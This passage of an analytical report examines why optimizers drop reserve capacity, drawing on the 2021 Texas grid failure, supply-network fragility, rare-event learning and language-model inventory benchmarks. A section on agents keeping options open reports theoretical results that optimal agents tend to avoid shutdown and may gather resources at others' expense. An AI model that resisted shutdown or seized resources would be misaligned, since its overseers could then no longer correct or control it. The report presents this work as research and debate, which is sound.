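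The optimum did not depend heavily on the weather data or the assumed cost of an outage. It rose to 12 percent when the consultants used only the latest 15 years of weather, which were hotter, and ranged from 10.25 to 13.25 percent when they varied the value of lost load from $5,000 to $30,000.

The 11 percent figure was a benchmark, not a target. Investment depended on what generators could earn, and therefore on the market's price cap, which was also $9,000 per megawatt-hour. Brattle had recommended a cap at about this level so that prices during a shortage would reflect what the shortage cost customers. Carden and Dombrowsky estimated that the market rules would support a 12.25 percent margin, slightly above the optimum, because the rules pushed prices above the value of energy when reserves ran low.

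### The storm of February 2021

Arctic air reached Texas in the second week of February 2021. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets reliability rules for North American grids (NERC), describes what followed. From the morning of 15 February, an average of 34,000 megawatts of generating capacity on the ERCOT grid was unavailable for more than two days, nearly half of the highest winter demand the grid had ever served. Operators cut power to customers for almost three days, by as much as 20,000 megawatts at a time. In the first hours they came within minutes of losing more plants, which could have blacked out the entire grid.

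More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days. At least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Estimates of the damage to the Texas economy range from $80 billion to $130 billion.

Across Texas and the neighbouring regions, freezing equipment caused 44 percent of the plant failures. Fuel problems caused 31 percent, mostly because gas wells and processing plants had frozen or lost power. Mechanical or electrical faults caused another 21 percent and became more common as the temperature fell. In 81 percent of the freezing failures, the temperature was still above the minimum the owner said the unit was designed for.

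### What the calculation got wrong

Treating severe cold as more likely would probably have changed the consultants' results little, because cold weather in their simulations raised demand but did not break the plants. Without the cuts, demand in the 2021 storm would have reached about 76,800 megawatts. That is 14 percent more than ERCOT had forecast for an extreme winter, but 7 percent below the summer peak the consultants were planning for. *The Impact of Uncertainty on the Need and Design of Capacity Remuneration* (de Sisternes and Parsons, 2016) explains that such extremes are hard to predict because they are rare and the grid keeps changing, so only recent history is of much use. But cold weather had already threatened grids in Texas or nearby in 2011, 2014 and 2018, and the consultants could have given those winters more weight, since all three were among their 40 weather years.

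Their treatment of breakdowns was a much larger problem. The simulations drew breakdowns at random from plants' past records, and on average 5.9 percent of conventional capacity was out of service unexpectedly. If the study's 68,400 megawatts of conventional capacity consisted of 342 units of 200 megawatts, each failing independently, about 4,000 megawatts would be out on average, and the total would hardly ever exceed 8,000. Independent failures could not plausibly have produced outages like those in the storm, even allowing for the wind farms and planned outages included in the 34,000 megawatts.

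The consultants had tested their breakdown figures against the three days of highest demand in 2018, all in July. The model overestimated outages on those days, at over 3,000 megawatts compared with an actual figure of about 2,000. A test on July days couldn't show how much capacity would fail in a freeze. Carden and Dombrowsky knew this, and explain in a footnote that they focused on the summer peak and left out "common mode failures related to winter weather extremes", as well as problems with gas delivery.

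The omission made a large difference to the average. By one estimate that FERC and NERC cite, the storm cut off about 14,000 megawatts for 70.5 hours, or nearly 1 million megawatt-hours. One such storm every 40 years would add about 25,000 megawatt-hours a year, almost six times the total that the model predicted at a margin of 11 percent. The average would then have depended mostly on a single event, as in a heavy-tailed distribution.

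The study probably also set the price of outages too low. Damage of $80 billion to $130 billion is roughly $80,000 to $130,000 for each megawatt-hour that customers lost, or 9 to 15 times the value the study used. A three-day blackout in freezing weather does more harm per hour than a short one, because pipes burst and houses become dangerously cold. The assumption that damage grows in proportion to the energy lost, which Lijesen and Vollaard also made, does not hold here.

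Estimates of a blackout's losses can be far too low. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, whose work FERC and NERC describe, multiplied the lost energy by average values of $6,733 per megawatt-hour for firms and $117.60 for households to estimate a loss of $4.3 billion. At the household rate, a home that would have used 1.5 kilowatts lost only about $12 from the entire blackout. Even so, the analysts concluded that Texas could justify spending up to $430 million a year on prevention if such a storm came once in ten years. If the true loss was $80 billion, the same spending would be worthwhile even if such a storm came only once in 186 years.

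Hogan (2020) warned in *Optimization* that optimization without good energy prices creates "false precision", but a better price would not have been enough here. Setting the value of lost load at $30,000 raised the best margin to only 13.25 percent, and the model would have filled that margin with more gas turbines.

More turbines would have been the wrong kind of reserve. ERCOT already expected to have 82,500 megawatts available that winter, 43 percent more than the normal peak of 57,700. Raising the study's margin from 11 to 15.75 percent would add about 3,800 megawatts. If the new turbines had failed at the same rate as the rest of the fleet, about 2,300 megawatts would have kept running, far less than the 20,000 that ERCOT had to cut.

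Connections to other regions worked better. SPP, a neighbouring grid operator, had an average of 20,000 megawatts unavailable for four days, but it cut off customers for only just over four hours in total because it could import power from places the cold had missed. ERCOT's links to other grids could carry only about 1,200 megawatts.

The main failure was therefore the assumption that plants break down independently, which also hid the need for a different kind of reserve. This supports the better-model reply, because a planner whose model allowed plants and gas wells to freeze together would have seen the value of insulation, backup fuel and stronger links to other grids. It also weakens the critics' case for treating idle capacity as the measure of resilience. But a better model would not have settled who should pay for these measures. After the 2011 freeze, federal investigators recommended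 that owners prepare their plants for extreme cold, and the owners objected that they might not recover the cost.

### Limits on the worst case

In August 2024 the Public Utility Commission of Texas adopted the ERCOT grid's first reliability standard, under which shortages should occur no more than once in ten years on average. The standard also requires shortages to last less than 12 hours and the cuts to be small enough for utilities to rotate them safely among customers, with a small tolerance for exceptions to the limits on duration and size.

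The limits on length and size matter because counting shortages alone can miss a catastrophe. Carden and Dombrowsky counted each day with a shortage as one event. A three-day blackout every 40 years is then 0.075 events a year, which would pass the one-in-ten test if there were no other shortages.

A standard like this applies a limit that people have chosen instead of seeking the lowest average cost. De Sisternes and Parsons describe both the acceptable frequency of shortages and the value of lost load as essentially social choices, and old standards can make these choices look more settled than they are. ERCOT has since had Brattle survey homes and businesses in its region to estimate a value of lost load for planning.

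Strict limits can also be expensive. In *Dismiss local flexibility*, a 2026 conference poster, Fordham, Hvidsten and colleagues modelled the cheapest net-zero electricity system for Europe in 2050. When they let the system leave up to 1 percent of the year's demand unmet, instead of requiring it to meet all demand, the total cost fell by 4.8 percent. Investment in simple gas turbines, which the poster describes as insurance for reliability, collapsed as soon as they relaxed the requirement. Investment in storage also fell, while new transmission rose slightly.

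Leaving 1 percent of demand unmet is about fifty times the share that Lijesen and Vollaard considered best for the Netherlands. Saving 4.8 percent of the cost by giving up 1 percent of the energy means that each missing megawatt-hour saves about 4.8 times the average cost of supplying one. If the average is €100, the saving is €480, while the Dutch outage figures imply a loss of about €3,000. On those numbers, customers would be worse off if the power simply went out. Fordham and colleagues intend local buffers to cover the gap, so the saving is real only if those buffers cost less than the turbines they replace. The model also doesn't yet include uncertainty about the weather, although the turbines would be needed most in a bad year for weather.

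## Would the optimizer keep buffers whose benefits go to others?

A buffer can be well worth its cost even when most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. Texas plant owners objected that they might not recover the cost of winter protection, without disputing the odds of another freeze.

Suppose a failure has a 5 percent chance each year and would cost the owner 10 and its customers 90. A buffer costing 2 would prevent it. The buffer saves 5 on average, but only 0.5 of that goes to the owner, so an owner who counts only its own losses drops the buffer.

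The break-even probability is 20 percent for the owner and 2 percent for everyone together. If the true probability is between the two, an owner who estimates it correctly gives up a buffer that the group as a whole should want. An owner who wrongly estimated it at 25 percent would keep the buffer, but would give it up after learning the true probability.

Knowing when a failure will happen could persuade an owner to install a buffer when knowing the accurate odds would not. If the owner learned each January whether the failure would come that year, and could still install the buffer in time, it would pay 2 to avoid a certain loss of 10, which would also protect its customers. But if the owner bore only 1 of the total loss of 100, it would not pay 2 for the buffer even if it knew the failure was coming that year.

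The owner would keep the buffer if a rule made it pay more than 30 in compensation after a failure. The customers could also pay the owner the extra 1.5 it needs to break even, since they gain 4.5 in total from the buffer. If there are 90 customers who would each lose 1 in a failure, each should be willing to pay up to 0.05, and an equal share of the 1.5 is less than 0.02. But a customer who refuses to pay is still protected if the others pay, so the deal may collapse. The Rough gas store had a similar problem, since households would have received most of any savings.

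### Limited liability and rescues

Losses that fall on the owner first can also pass to other people. Under *limited liability*, shareholders can lose what they invested in a company, but its creditors cannot pursue them for more.

Suppose a company again has a 5 percent chance of a failure that a buffer costing 2 would prevent, and the failure would leave it owing 100 in damages. If the company has 100 of its own capital, the buffer saves its shareholders 5 on average, so they keep it. If it has only 20, they can lose no more than 20, so the buffer saves them 1 on average and they drop it. If a failure occurs, creditors and injured customers bear the other 80. The break-even amount of capital is 40, so a company with 60 that pays out 30 to shareholders no longer has a reason to keep the buffer.

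In an earlier example, a risk-neutral firm was careful because bankruptcy would have destroyed a valuable business. The same can happen here. If the company with 20 of capital also expects future profits worth 30, its shareholders would lose 50 in a failure, so they keep the buffer. Limited liability therefore does the most harm in companies with little capital and poor prospects.

Capponi, Du and Stiglitz mention in *Are Supply Networks Efficiently Resilient?* (2024) that more than 30 British energy companies failed in 2021 and 2022, when wholesale gas prices rose rapidly and they had not hedged enough. Limited liability may partly explain why they had not, but companies that simply misjudged gas prices would have failed in the same way.

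An expected rescue has a similar effect. For the company with 100 of capital, a 70 percent chance that the government would cover the whole loss cuts the buffer's average saving to shareholders from 5 to 1.5, so they drop it. They would keep it only if they put the chance of a rescue below 60 percent. An owner who underestimates the government's willingness to help holds more in reserve than one who judges it correctly.

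A rescue is also more likely when many companies fail together, because a government can let one bank close more easily than ten. Each bank therefore has less reason to protect itself against disasters that would also hit the others. A promise never to rescue anyone would help only if owners believed it.

### The profits of a shortage

A firm that can still supply its customers during a shortage may receive very high prices, which gives it a reason to hold capacity that benefits others. Texas based its price cap on this reasoning.

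In the main example, capacity costs 1 per unit and each missing unit costs customers 20. Suppose many small firms supply the market, and the price just covers their running costs on ordinary days but rises to 20 during a shortage. When firms have built 116.4 units in total, shortages occur on 5 percent of days, so an added unit earns 1 a day on average, which is what it costs. Firms that care only about their own profits therefore build 116.4 units, the amount that minimizes the total cost to everyone.

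| Price during a shortage | Days with a shortage | Capacity that firms build |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 112.8 |
| 20 | 5% | 116.4 |
| 40 | 2.5% | 119.6 |

The firms build too little if a price cap or public anger about profiteering holds the price at 10, and too much if market rules raise it to 40.

Firms can also hold too much when a buffer mainly takes business from rivals. Suppose one bakery's oven has a 10 percent chance of breaking down each year, and serving its customers would then bring in 60. A single spare oven, which costs 2 a year, could serve them all. But if two other bakeries each keep a spare and split the business, each earns an average of 3 a year from it, so both buy one even though the second oven adds nothing for the customers.

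A large supplier has the opposite incentive. If one company owned all 116.4 units, it would earn 20 on each during a shortage. Adding another unit would end the mildest shortages, which occur on about 1 percent of days, and the price would collapse on those days. The company would lose about 22 a day on average in high-priced sales and gain less than 1 from selling more.

Capponi and colleagues model a similar temptation. Several suppliers make inputs that are close but imperfect substitutes, so each has some power over its price. They must install part of their capacity before they know demand and supply conditions. More capacity lowers a supplier's costs, but the supplier passes part of the saving on to its customers, and with less capacity it can protect its profit margin by raising prices when supplies are short. Suppliers foresee this and tend to build too little.

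The model compares the suppliers with a planner who has the same information and technology. The planner would build more than the suppliers do, though still not enough for every contingency. This gap remains even if everyone is risk-neutral and large shocks never happen. Because the gap doesn't come from a difference in information, a better world model would not close it.

Capponi and colleagues recommend subsidies for capacity, more competition and more use of advance orders, which guarantee a supplier some demand before it builds capacity. *Resilience in Vertical Supply Chains* finds that when a government can't subsidize purchases between firms, its subsidies for resilience should be larger near the start of the chain than near the end, provided that buyers' bargaining power doesn't increase along the chain.

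### Supply networks on the edge

In March 2000 a fire stopped production at a Philips semiconductor plant. Ericsson could not replace the chips it bought there, lost sales estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars, and later left the mobile phone business. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2020) uses this case to motivate a model in which firms depend on specialized inputs from particular suppliers.

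Each supply relationship works with probability x. Firms can raise x by spending money, for instance on visiting their suppliers or finding more of them. A supplier may also fail to deliver because its own suppliers have failed.

Suppose every firm needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers for each. If a share r of firms can produce, any one supplier delivers with probability xr. A firm gets an input unless both suppliers fail, and it needs both inputs. In a network with very many tiers, r therefore has to satisfy

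r = (1 − (1 − xr)²)²

The largest solution gives the share of firms that can produce:

| Strength of each relationship (x) | Share of firms able to produce |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 99% |
| 0.90 | 97% |
| 0.85 | 86% |
| 0.84 | 0% |

The threshold is 27/32, or about 0.844. At that point 79 percent of firms can still produce. Below it, the only solution is that no firms can produce, because each failure causes more failures further along the chain.

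A planner would never leave the network at this edge, where a little more spending would protect a great deal of output. But each firm counts only its own profit, even though its spending also protects its customers and their customers. Elliott and colleagues prove that when firms have at least three inputs and choose their own spending, the network ends up at the edge across a range of conditions. As conditions worsen within this range, suppliers become less reliable, which gives each firm more reason to pay for backups. This keeps the network at the edge while output falls.

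Better information might not prevent a shock from making the network collapse. The shock is a surprise in the basic model, but Elliott and colleagues find that firms can remain on the verge of collapse even when they know the shock could happen, as long as it isn't too likely. All of them might prefer a binding agreement to spend more, but each would rather leave the spending to the others.

High profits from reliable production don't necessarily solve the problem either, because they attract new firms if the market is open to entry. Competition then reduces what each firm gains from being reliable, and relationships between firms can weaken until the network is again close to collapse.

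The sudden collapse depends on firms needing several inputs that they can't buy elsewhere. At a strength of 0.84, about 95 percent of firms could produce if they could buy on a *spot market*, where working suppliers sell for immediate delivery. But Capponi and colleagues warn that relying too much on spot markets makes suppliers underinvest even more.

The model also holds relationships fixed after the shock. Calvó López and Golub, in *Strategies to secure America's supply chains*, point out that whole economies can substitute in more ways than individual companies can. A real network would therefore probably recover some output as firms find new suppliers, though perhaps too slowly to save a firm in Ericsson's position.

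### Agents that keep their options open

In some theoretical work on AI agents, optimal plans often preserve options, which seems more encouraging. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state.

In a simple example, the agent reaches a fork where it can go left to one final state or right to any of three, and it cares only about its average reward over a very long time. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the final states in 24 ways. The highest reward is on the left in 6 of these and on the right in 18, so going right is optimal for three-quarters of the assignments.

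The general theorems require an exactly optimal policy and a kind of symmetry, in which the possibilities open after one action include a copy of those open after the other. "Most" reward functions means that, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favor the action with more possibilities as favor the other. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal agents will tend to avoid breaking a vase straight away, because that would leave them fewer options later. They also show that agents maximizing average reward will tend to avoid being shut down.

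This is weak support for the better-model reply. The agent at the fork already knows its rewards and goes straight to the best state, so it isn't waiting to learn anything. Only an observer who doesn't know the agent's reward function is uncertain. A company that minimizes cost has a particular objective, under which every idle unit is an expense, and we can't infer what the company will do from a result about most objectives.

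The options an agent keeps open are also its own. A company that sells its standby unit may lose few options it cares about, while its customers lose the ability to heat their homes in a cold week. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but they have no formal account of when this would happen.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested a related problem in simple grid worlds. An AI assistant that helped one user also reduced a bystander's ability to influence events in 27 to 96 percent of the generated worlds. The result depended strongly on the assistant's objective and capability.

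Later work disputes how much the theorems show about real agents. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends some results to policies that are nearly optimal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems still don't establish a claim strong enough to support the argument that power-seeking AI threatens humanity. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) offers a partial defense, but argues that such results are likely to predict behaviour better when agents have a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Decisions about standby units rarely offer that chance.

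### Rewarding an agent for what it could do next

Designers can also put the value of options into the objective. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give an agent an extra reward for remaining able to do other tasks after the current one. In the basic version, the extra reward in a final state s is

β × the average of γ^N(s)

N(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to reach a possible future goal from s, and the average weights all such goals equally. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so nearer goals count for more and unreachable ones count for nothing. The weight β sets how much future tasks matter relative to the current one. If γ is 0.99, a goal that is five steps away and requires an intact vase contributes 0.95 to the average before weighting, and breaking the vase reduces this to zero.

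This reward can also make the agent interfere with people. In one test world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who will eat it. The agent can preserve future tasks involving the sushi by taking it away. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent with an imaginary copy that has done nothing since the start. The agent gets no reward for keeping a goal reachable if it would have become unreachable anyway.

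They tested the method in small grid worlds. In one, a vase stands on the shortest path. In another, the agent has to push a box aside and can either leave it movable or jam it in a corner. In the last two, the agent collects coins among two or three boxes that it could jam against walls. The table shows the average number of unwanted actions in each run:

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes and coins |
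|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, compared with doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding an agent for being able to return to the start fails when the task requires something irreversible, such as collecting a coin. The agent loses that reward by doing the task, so it has no reason to treat the boxes carefully. With three boxes, the exact future-task method ran out of memory. An agent using a neural network approximation caused about 1 side effect per run, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward.

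An agent with this reward would have a reason to keep the standby unit, because selling it would rule out tasks that need it. It would have much less reason to build a new one, since it earns the full extra reward by preserving the options it would have had if it had done nothing. It would also give equal weight to useful and useless goals, so it might protect equipment that nobody will ever need. The researchers set β as high as they could while the agent still completed its task, but a power company would have to decide how much each option was worth.

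*Be Considerate* (2021) objects that some earlier methods consider only the agent's own future abilities, and adds the future welfare and agency of others to the agent's reward. This addition is unnecessary when the agent itself will have to do the later work. In *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot arranging blocks estimates how much work later tasks will take on average before it acts, so it puts a block somewhere slightly less convenient now to avoid moving it again. A better forecast is enough here because the robot's objective already includes the later work.

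### What happens to whatever the objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies incomplete objectives in general. People care about several attributes of the world, but the objective they give a robot includes only some of them. All the attributes compete for limited resources, so the robot can't keep raising some without lowering others.

Their example is a website that ranks posts. Its designers care equally about four scores, which measure advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. The squares of the scores cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 and the other two at 6.4, for a total of 18.8. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement might first raise the total to 20, with every score at 5. But it will continue until revenue and engagement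 reach 7.1 and the other two fall to zero, for a total of 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one remained higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to improve its score. The lowest possible value might be acceptable, so to guarantee an arbitrarily large loss, they also have to assume that an omitted attribute can fall far enough and that gains elsewhere eventually stop making up for it.

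The robot in this model makes no mistakes about the world, so all the harm comes from the objective. A buffer that matters only to customers would be an omitted attribute, so the robot would use the buffer's resources for something else. A buffer that also helps the owner might survive. In the first example, the owner would keep a buffer that cost 0.4 because it saves them 0.5.

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the training of language models. It divides the true reward into a part used in training and a part left out, and describes cases where the policy that earns the most of the first part earns less of the total reward than another policy would.

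Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to forbid the robot from changing any attribute that its objective omits, which would work like a fixed reserve requirement. Any improvement in its score is then a real improvement, but someone has to know which attributes to hold fixed. The other is to update the objective regularly so that it covers whatever people would currently gain most from improving. This works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. It also assumes that people can see every attribute they care about, and a reserve that nobody has needed for years is hard to see.

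## Do systems that learn from experience come to value buffers?

A reserve that nobody has needed for years is also hard for a learning system to value. The planners in most of the examples so far knew the odds of a disaster. A system that learns from experience has to estimate those odds from its own record, which may not include a rare disaster.

Suppose a buffer costs $1,000 a day and prevents a loss of $5 million that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each day. It saves $5,000 a day on average, five times its cost. A company gives a program 1,000 days of records and has it find the policy that would have cost least. If the days are independent, the probability that the record contains no disaster is

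0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

In that case the buffer would have cost $1 million and saved nothing, so the program drops it. It would do the same even if the buffer were worth 50 times its cost, because a loss that isn't in the record doesn't affect the calculation.

Another 37 percent of records contain exactly one disaster and give the right odds. The remaining 26 percent contain two or more and make the buffer look better than it is. The estimate is correct on average over all the records the company might have had, but the company has only one record.

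A short memory makes the problem worse. Programs often give more weight to recent data so that they can follow changes in demand. If this one used only the latest 100 days, its data would include no disaster about 90 percent of the time. It would adopt the buffer after each disaster and drop it 100 days later, no matter how many disasters had already occurred.

Records from 20 similar companies would almost certainly include a disaster if each company's risk were independent. But if one cold spell would hit all 20 together, their records of the same 1,000 days would add little to what one company's records show.

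### What a quiet record rules out

A quiet record still puts a limit on the odds. If the daily probability is q, the chance of n days without a disaster is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for q gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the 95 percent upper bound: if q were any higher, such a quiet record would turn up less than 5 percent of the time.

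After 1,000 quiet days the bound is 0.3 percent, three times the true probability in the example. At that probability the buffer would save 15 times its cost. The record is also consistent with a buffer that saves nothing.

To be 95 percent confident that a buffer isn't worth its cost, a planner needs about 3L/h quiet periods, where L is the loss it prevents and h is its cost per period. Here that is 15,000 days, or 41 years. The standby unit at the start of the report prevented a loss 125 times its annual cost, so its owner would need about 375 quiet years and had six. (The 3/n rule is rough for so few years. The exact bound after six quiet years is 39 percent a year.)

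The rule also applies only to independent trials. A thousand consecutive days include about three winters, so if the disaster can come only in a very cold winter, n is 3 and the bound is 63 percent per winter. Even with the 40 weather years in the Texas reserve study, an unseen kind of winter could have a probability of up to 7 percent a year.

### Starting from a prior

A risk-neutral planner needs a single probability to multiply by the loss, and the upper bound is not a forecast of that probability. The planner can get one by starting with a *prior*, a belief about the odds held before seeing the record. A convenient kind of prior works like an imaginary earlier record. If that imaginary record contains one disaster in m days, the estimate after n real days without a disaster is 1/(m + n).

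| Starting point | Estimate after 1,000 quiet days | Average saving per day | Keep the buffer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior, observed frequency only | 0 | $0 | No |
| Every probability equally likely (m = 2) | 1 in 1,002 | $4,990 | Yes |
| One disaster in 1,000 days | 1 in 2,000 | $2,500 | Yes |
| One disaster in 10,000 days | 1 in 11,000 | $455 | No |

The planners in the table have seen the same 1,000 days and disagree only because of their priors. A good prior has to come from outside the record, for example from engineers who know the temperature at which pipes freeze.

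The prior's influence fades as quiet days accumulate. A planner whose prior is one disaster in 1,000 days will drop the buffer after 4,000 quiet days. But if the true odds are 1 in 1,000 per day, there is only about a 2 percent chance that the first 4,000 days will all be quiet, so this planner is much less likely to be misled than the program with no prior.

### People who learn from samples

People make a similar mistake when they have to learn the odds for themselves. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students choices between two gambles. Half the students read the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen, and each click showed one random payoff from that button's gamble. They could click as often as they liked before choosing one gamble to play for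 real money. Each student faced three of the six problems, so 25 students in each group answered each problem.

| Option with the better average | Alternative | Chose the better average after a description | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
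| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The third problem resembles the decision to pay for a buffer, because it offers a choice between a small certain loss and a small chance of a large one. Most students who read the odds accepted the certain loss, while most who learned from samples took the risk. In all six problems, the students who sampled chose as if they gave the rare outcome less weight than those who read the odds, though the difference in the second problem was small enough to be chance.

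Small samples explain much of this. The typical student clicked about 15 times, or seven times per button. Someone who draws seven times from the risky option in the third problem has a 48 percent chance of never seeing the loss. Twelve of the 25 students saw the loss less often than its odds implied, and all 12 took the risk. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected, seven (54 percent) paid to avoid it. That is fairly close to the 64 percent among students who read the odds, although the groups are tiny.

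Recent draws also seem to influence choices more than earlier ones. Hertwig and colleagues could predict 75 percent of the choices from the second half of each student's sample, but only 59 percent from the first half. A rare event is unlikely to be among the last few draws, however long the sample, so people who give recent draws more weight would underweight it even after plenty of experience.

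Researchers disagree about how much of the gap small samples explain. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) report that Fox and Hadar attributed the gap to sampling error in 2006, but argue that sampling error doesn't fully explain the underweighting. If Fox and Hadar are right, longer records would be enough to correct the underweighting.

The experiment gives some support to the view that an optimizer with a better model would keep buffers, since the share of people who paid for protection more than doubled when they had accurate odds. Those who wrongly went without protection lost little, because paying was only slightly better on average, but the same habit would lose them much more if a buffer were worth five times its cost.

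### Making disasters common in simulation

A program can train in a simulator on disasters that its record doesn't contain. Suppose the company simulates 1,000 days and raises the daily chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, so that the program encounters about 100 disasters. If the program treated the simulated rate as the real one, it would calculate that the buffer saves $500,000 a day.

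*Importance sampling* corrects for this by weighting each simulated day by its true probability divided by its simulated probability. Disaster days get a weight of 0.001/0.1, or 0.01, and ordinary days get 0.999/0.9, or 1.11. The 100 disasters then count as one, and the estimated saving is the correct $5,000 a day. The estimate also varies much less. Its standard deviation is about $470 from 1,000 simulated days, compared with about $5,000 from 1,000 real days, which is as large as the saving.

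*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) applies this to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The program also adjusts how often disasters occur in the simulator, making them more frequent when they contribute more to the total reward or loss.

They compared their method with a standard learning method in small artificial environments with a 1-in-1,000 event. Their method gave better estimates, even though they gave the standard method 2,300 steps for every one of theirs, enough for a 90 percent chance of seeing the event at least once.

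Their larger test was a simulated telecommunications network that joined ten North American cities with nine links and had no alternative routes. Each link failed about once in four years, for around 12 hours, and undelivered traffic brought large penalties. The program ended up simulating a failure of each link every 54 days. It quickly found a stable estimate of what the network was worth, while the standard method's estimates swung widely and took much longer to settle. But the program was only evaluating a fixed building plan, so it could not choose to add backup routes.

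Frank and colleagues assume that the designer knows which rare events can happen and how likely they are. The program can learn the consequences of these events from the simulator, but not their odds. If the company entered odds of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the estimated saving would fall to $500 a day and the program would drop the buffer, even after practising on 100 disasters. Frank and colleagues expect the true odds to be hard to learn from data in practice.

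They also assume that the agent's actions don't affect the chance of a rare event. This holds for a storm that cuts a cable, but not for a plant that breaks down because the agent ran it too hard. More practice also doesn't help with events nobody thought to simulate. Innes, Lascarides and colleagues (2018) point out in *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* that a farmer who has never heard of a crop fungus is unlikely to discover it just by planting more barley.

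### Language models as newsvendors

Language models learn from text that describes many shortages and breakdowns, so they start with more than a company's own records. This knowledge could work like a prior. Several recent experiments test how well these models choose stock levels.

In the simplest tests the model knows the odds and only has to find the best order under the newsvendor rule. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, tested three older models over 15 rounds with feedback. Each unit sold for 12 francs and cost either 3 or 9, and the prompt gave the distribution of demand. When demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300, the average orders were:

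| Cost per unit | Best order | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | LLaMA-8B | People in an earlier study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 francs | 225 | 182 | 176 | 148 | 177 |
| 9 francs | 75 | 175 | 169 | 158 | 134 |

Average demand is about 150 units, so the best order is 75 units above average demand when stock is cheap and 75 below it when stock is expensive. The models ordered too little in the first case and too much in the second. When the cost tripled, GPT-4 lowered its order by only 7 units instead of the optimal 150.

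Holding too much did more damage than holding too little. When stock is cheap, GPT-4's average order would earn about 4 percent less than the best order. When stock is expensive, its average order would lose more than 80 francs a round, while the best order would earn more than 110. Liu and colleagues report that the biases persisted even when the prompt included the formula for the best order.

In *AIM-Bench*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on five models. When stock was cheap, GPT-4o ordered close to average demand, leaving almost no buffer. GPT-4.1 held about 60 percent of the best buffer, DeepSeek-V3 ordered less than average demand, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no bias towards average demand.

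They also had the models restock over many periods, with random demand and random delivery times:

| Model | Average stock, in periods of demand | Periods out of stock | Average cost per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.4 | 25% | 332 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.1 | 29% | 542 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 6.8 | 26% | 649 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.7 | 54% | 794 |
| GPT-4o | 4.6 | 46% | 1,090 |

Qwen-2.5 held nearly three times as much stock as GPT-4.1 and ran out just as often. Much of its stock must therefore have arrived at the wrong time. DeepSeek-V3 held the least stock and ran out in more than half the periods.

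Zhao and colleagues compare the models' orders with those that would have been best in hindsight. GPT-4.1 came much closer to the best orders than Qwen-2.5 or GPT-4o did. But an order chosen in hindsight contains no buffer, because it matches demand that has already happened. The comparison therefore measures ordering errors, but it doesn't show how much reserve a model should have kept while demand was still uncertain.

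### Lost orders and the price of a shortage

Baek, Fu and colleagues built a larger benchmark of 1,320 restocking problems for *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026). They report their main results for Gemini 3 Flash. They varied the profit lost on a missing unit from 1 to 19 times the cost of holding a unit for one period, which should lead to very different buffers.

The model hardly responded to the cost of a shortage. It had stock left over in 74 percent of periods when shortages were cheap and 76 percent when they were expensive, while a standard restocking formula went from 47 to 60 percent. Without delivery delays, the best figures would be about 50 and 95 percent, so the model probably held too much when shortages were cheap and too little when they were expensive. Because delivery delays make those targets impossible to hit exactly, Baek and colleagues compare only how strongly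 each method responds.

The model did better than the formula when deliveries became unreliable. In a third of the problems, each order had a 1-in-4 chance of never arriving, and orders that did arrive took one to three periods. The formula, which assumes that every order arrives on schedule, earned 15 percent of the profit from an ideal plan that met all demand and never had stock left over. The model earned 35 percent, and a model that could see the formula's recommendation and override it earned 39 percent.

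A disruption that removes a quarter of all orders is common enough for an agent to learn about it within a few periods. The version that combined the model with the formula was also told in its prompt that the formula could not detect lost orders.

### Panic orders in the Beer Game

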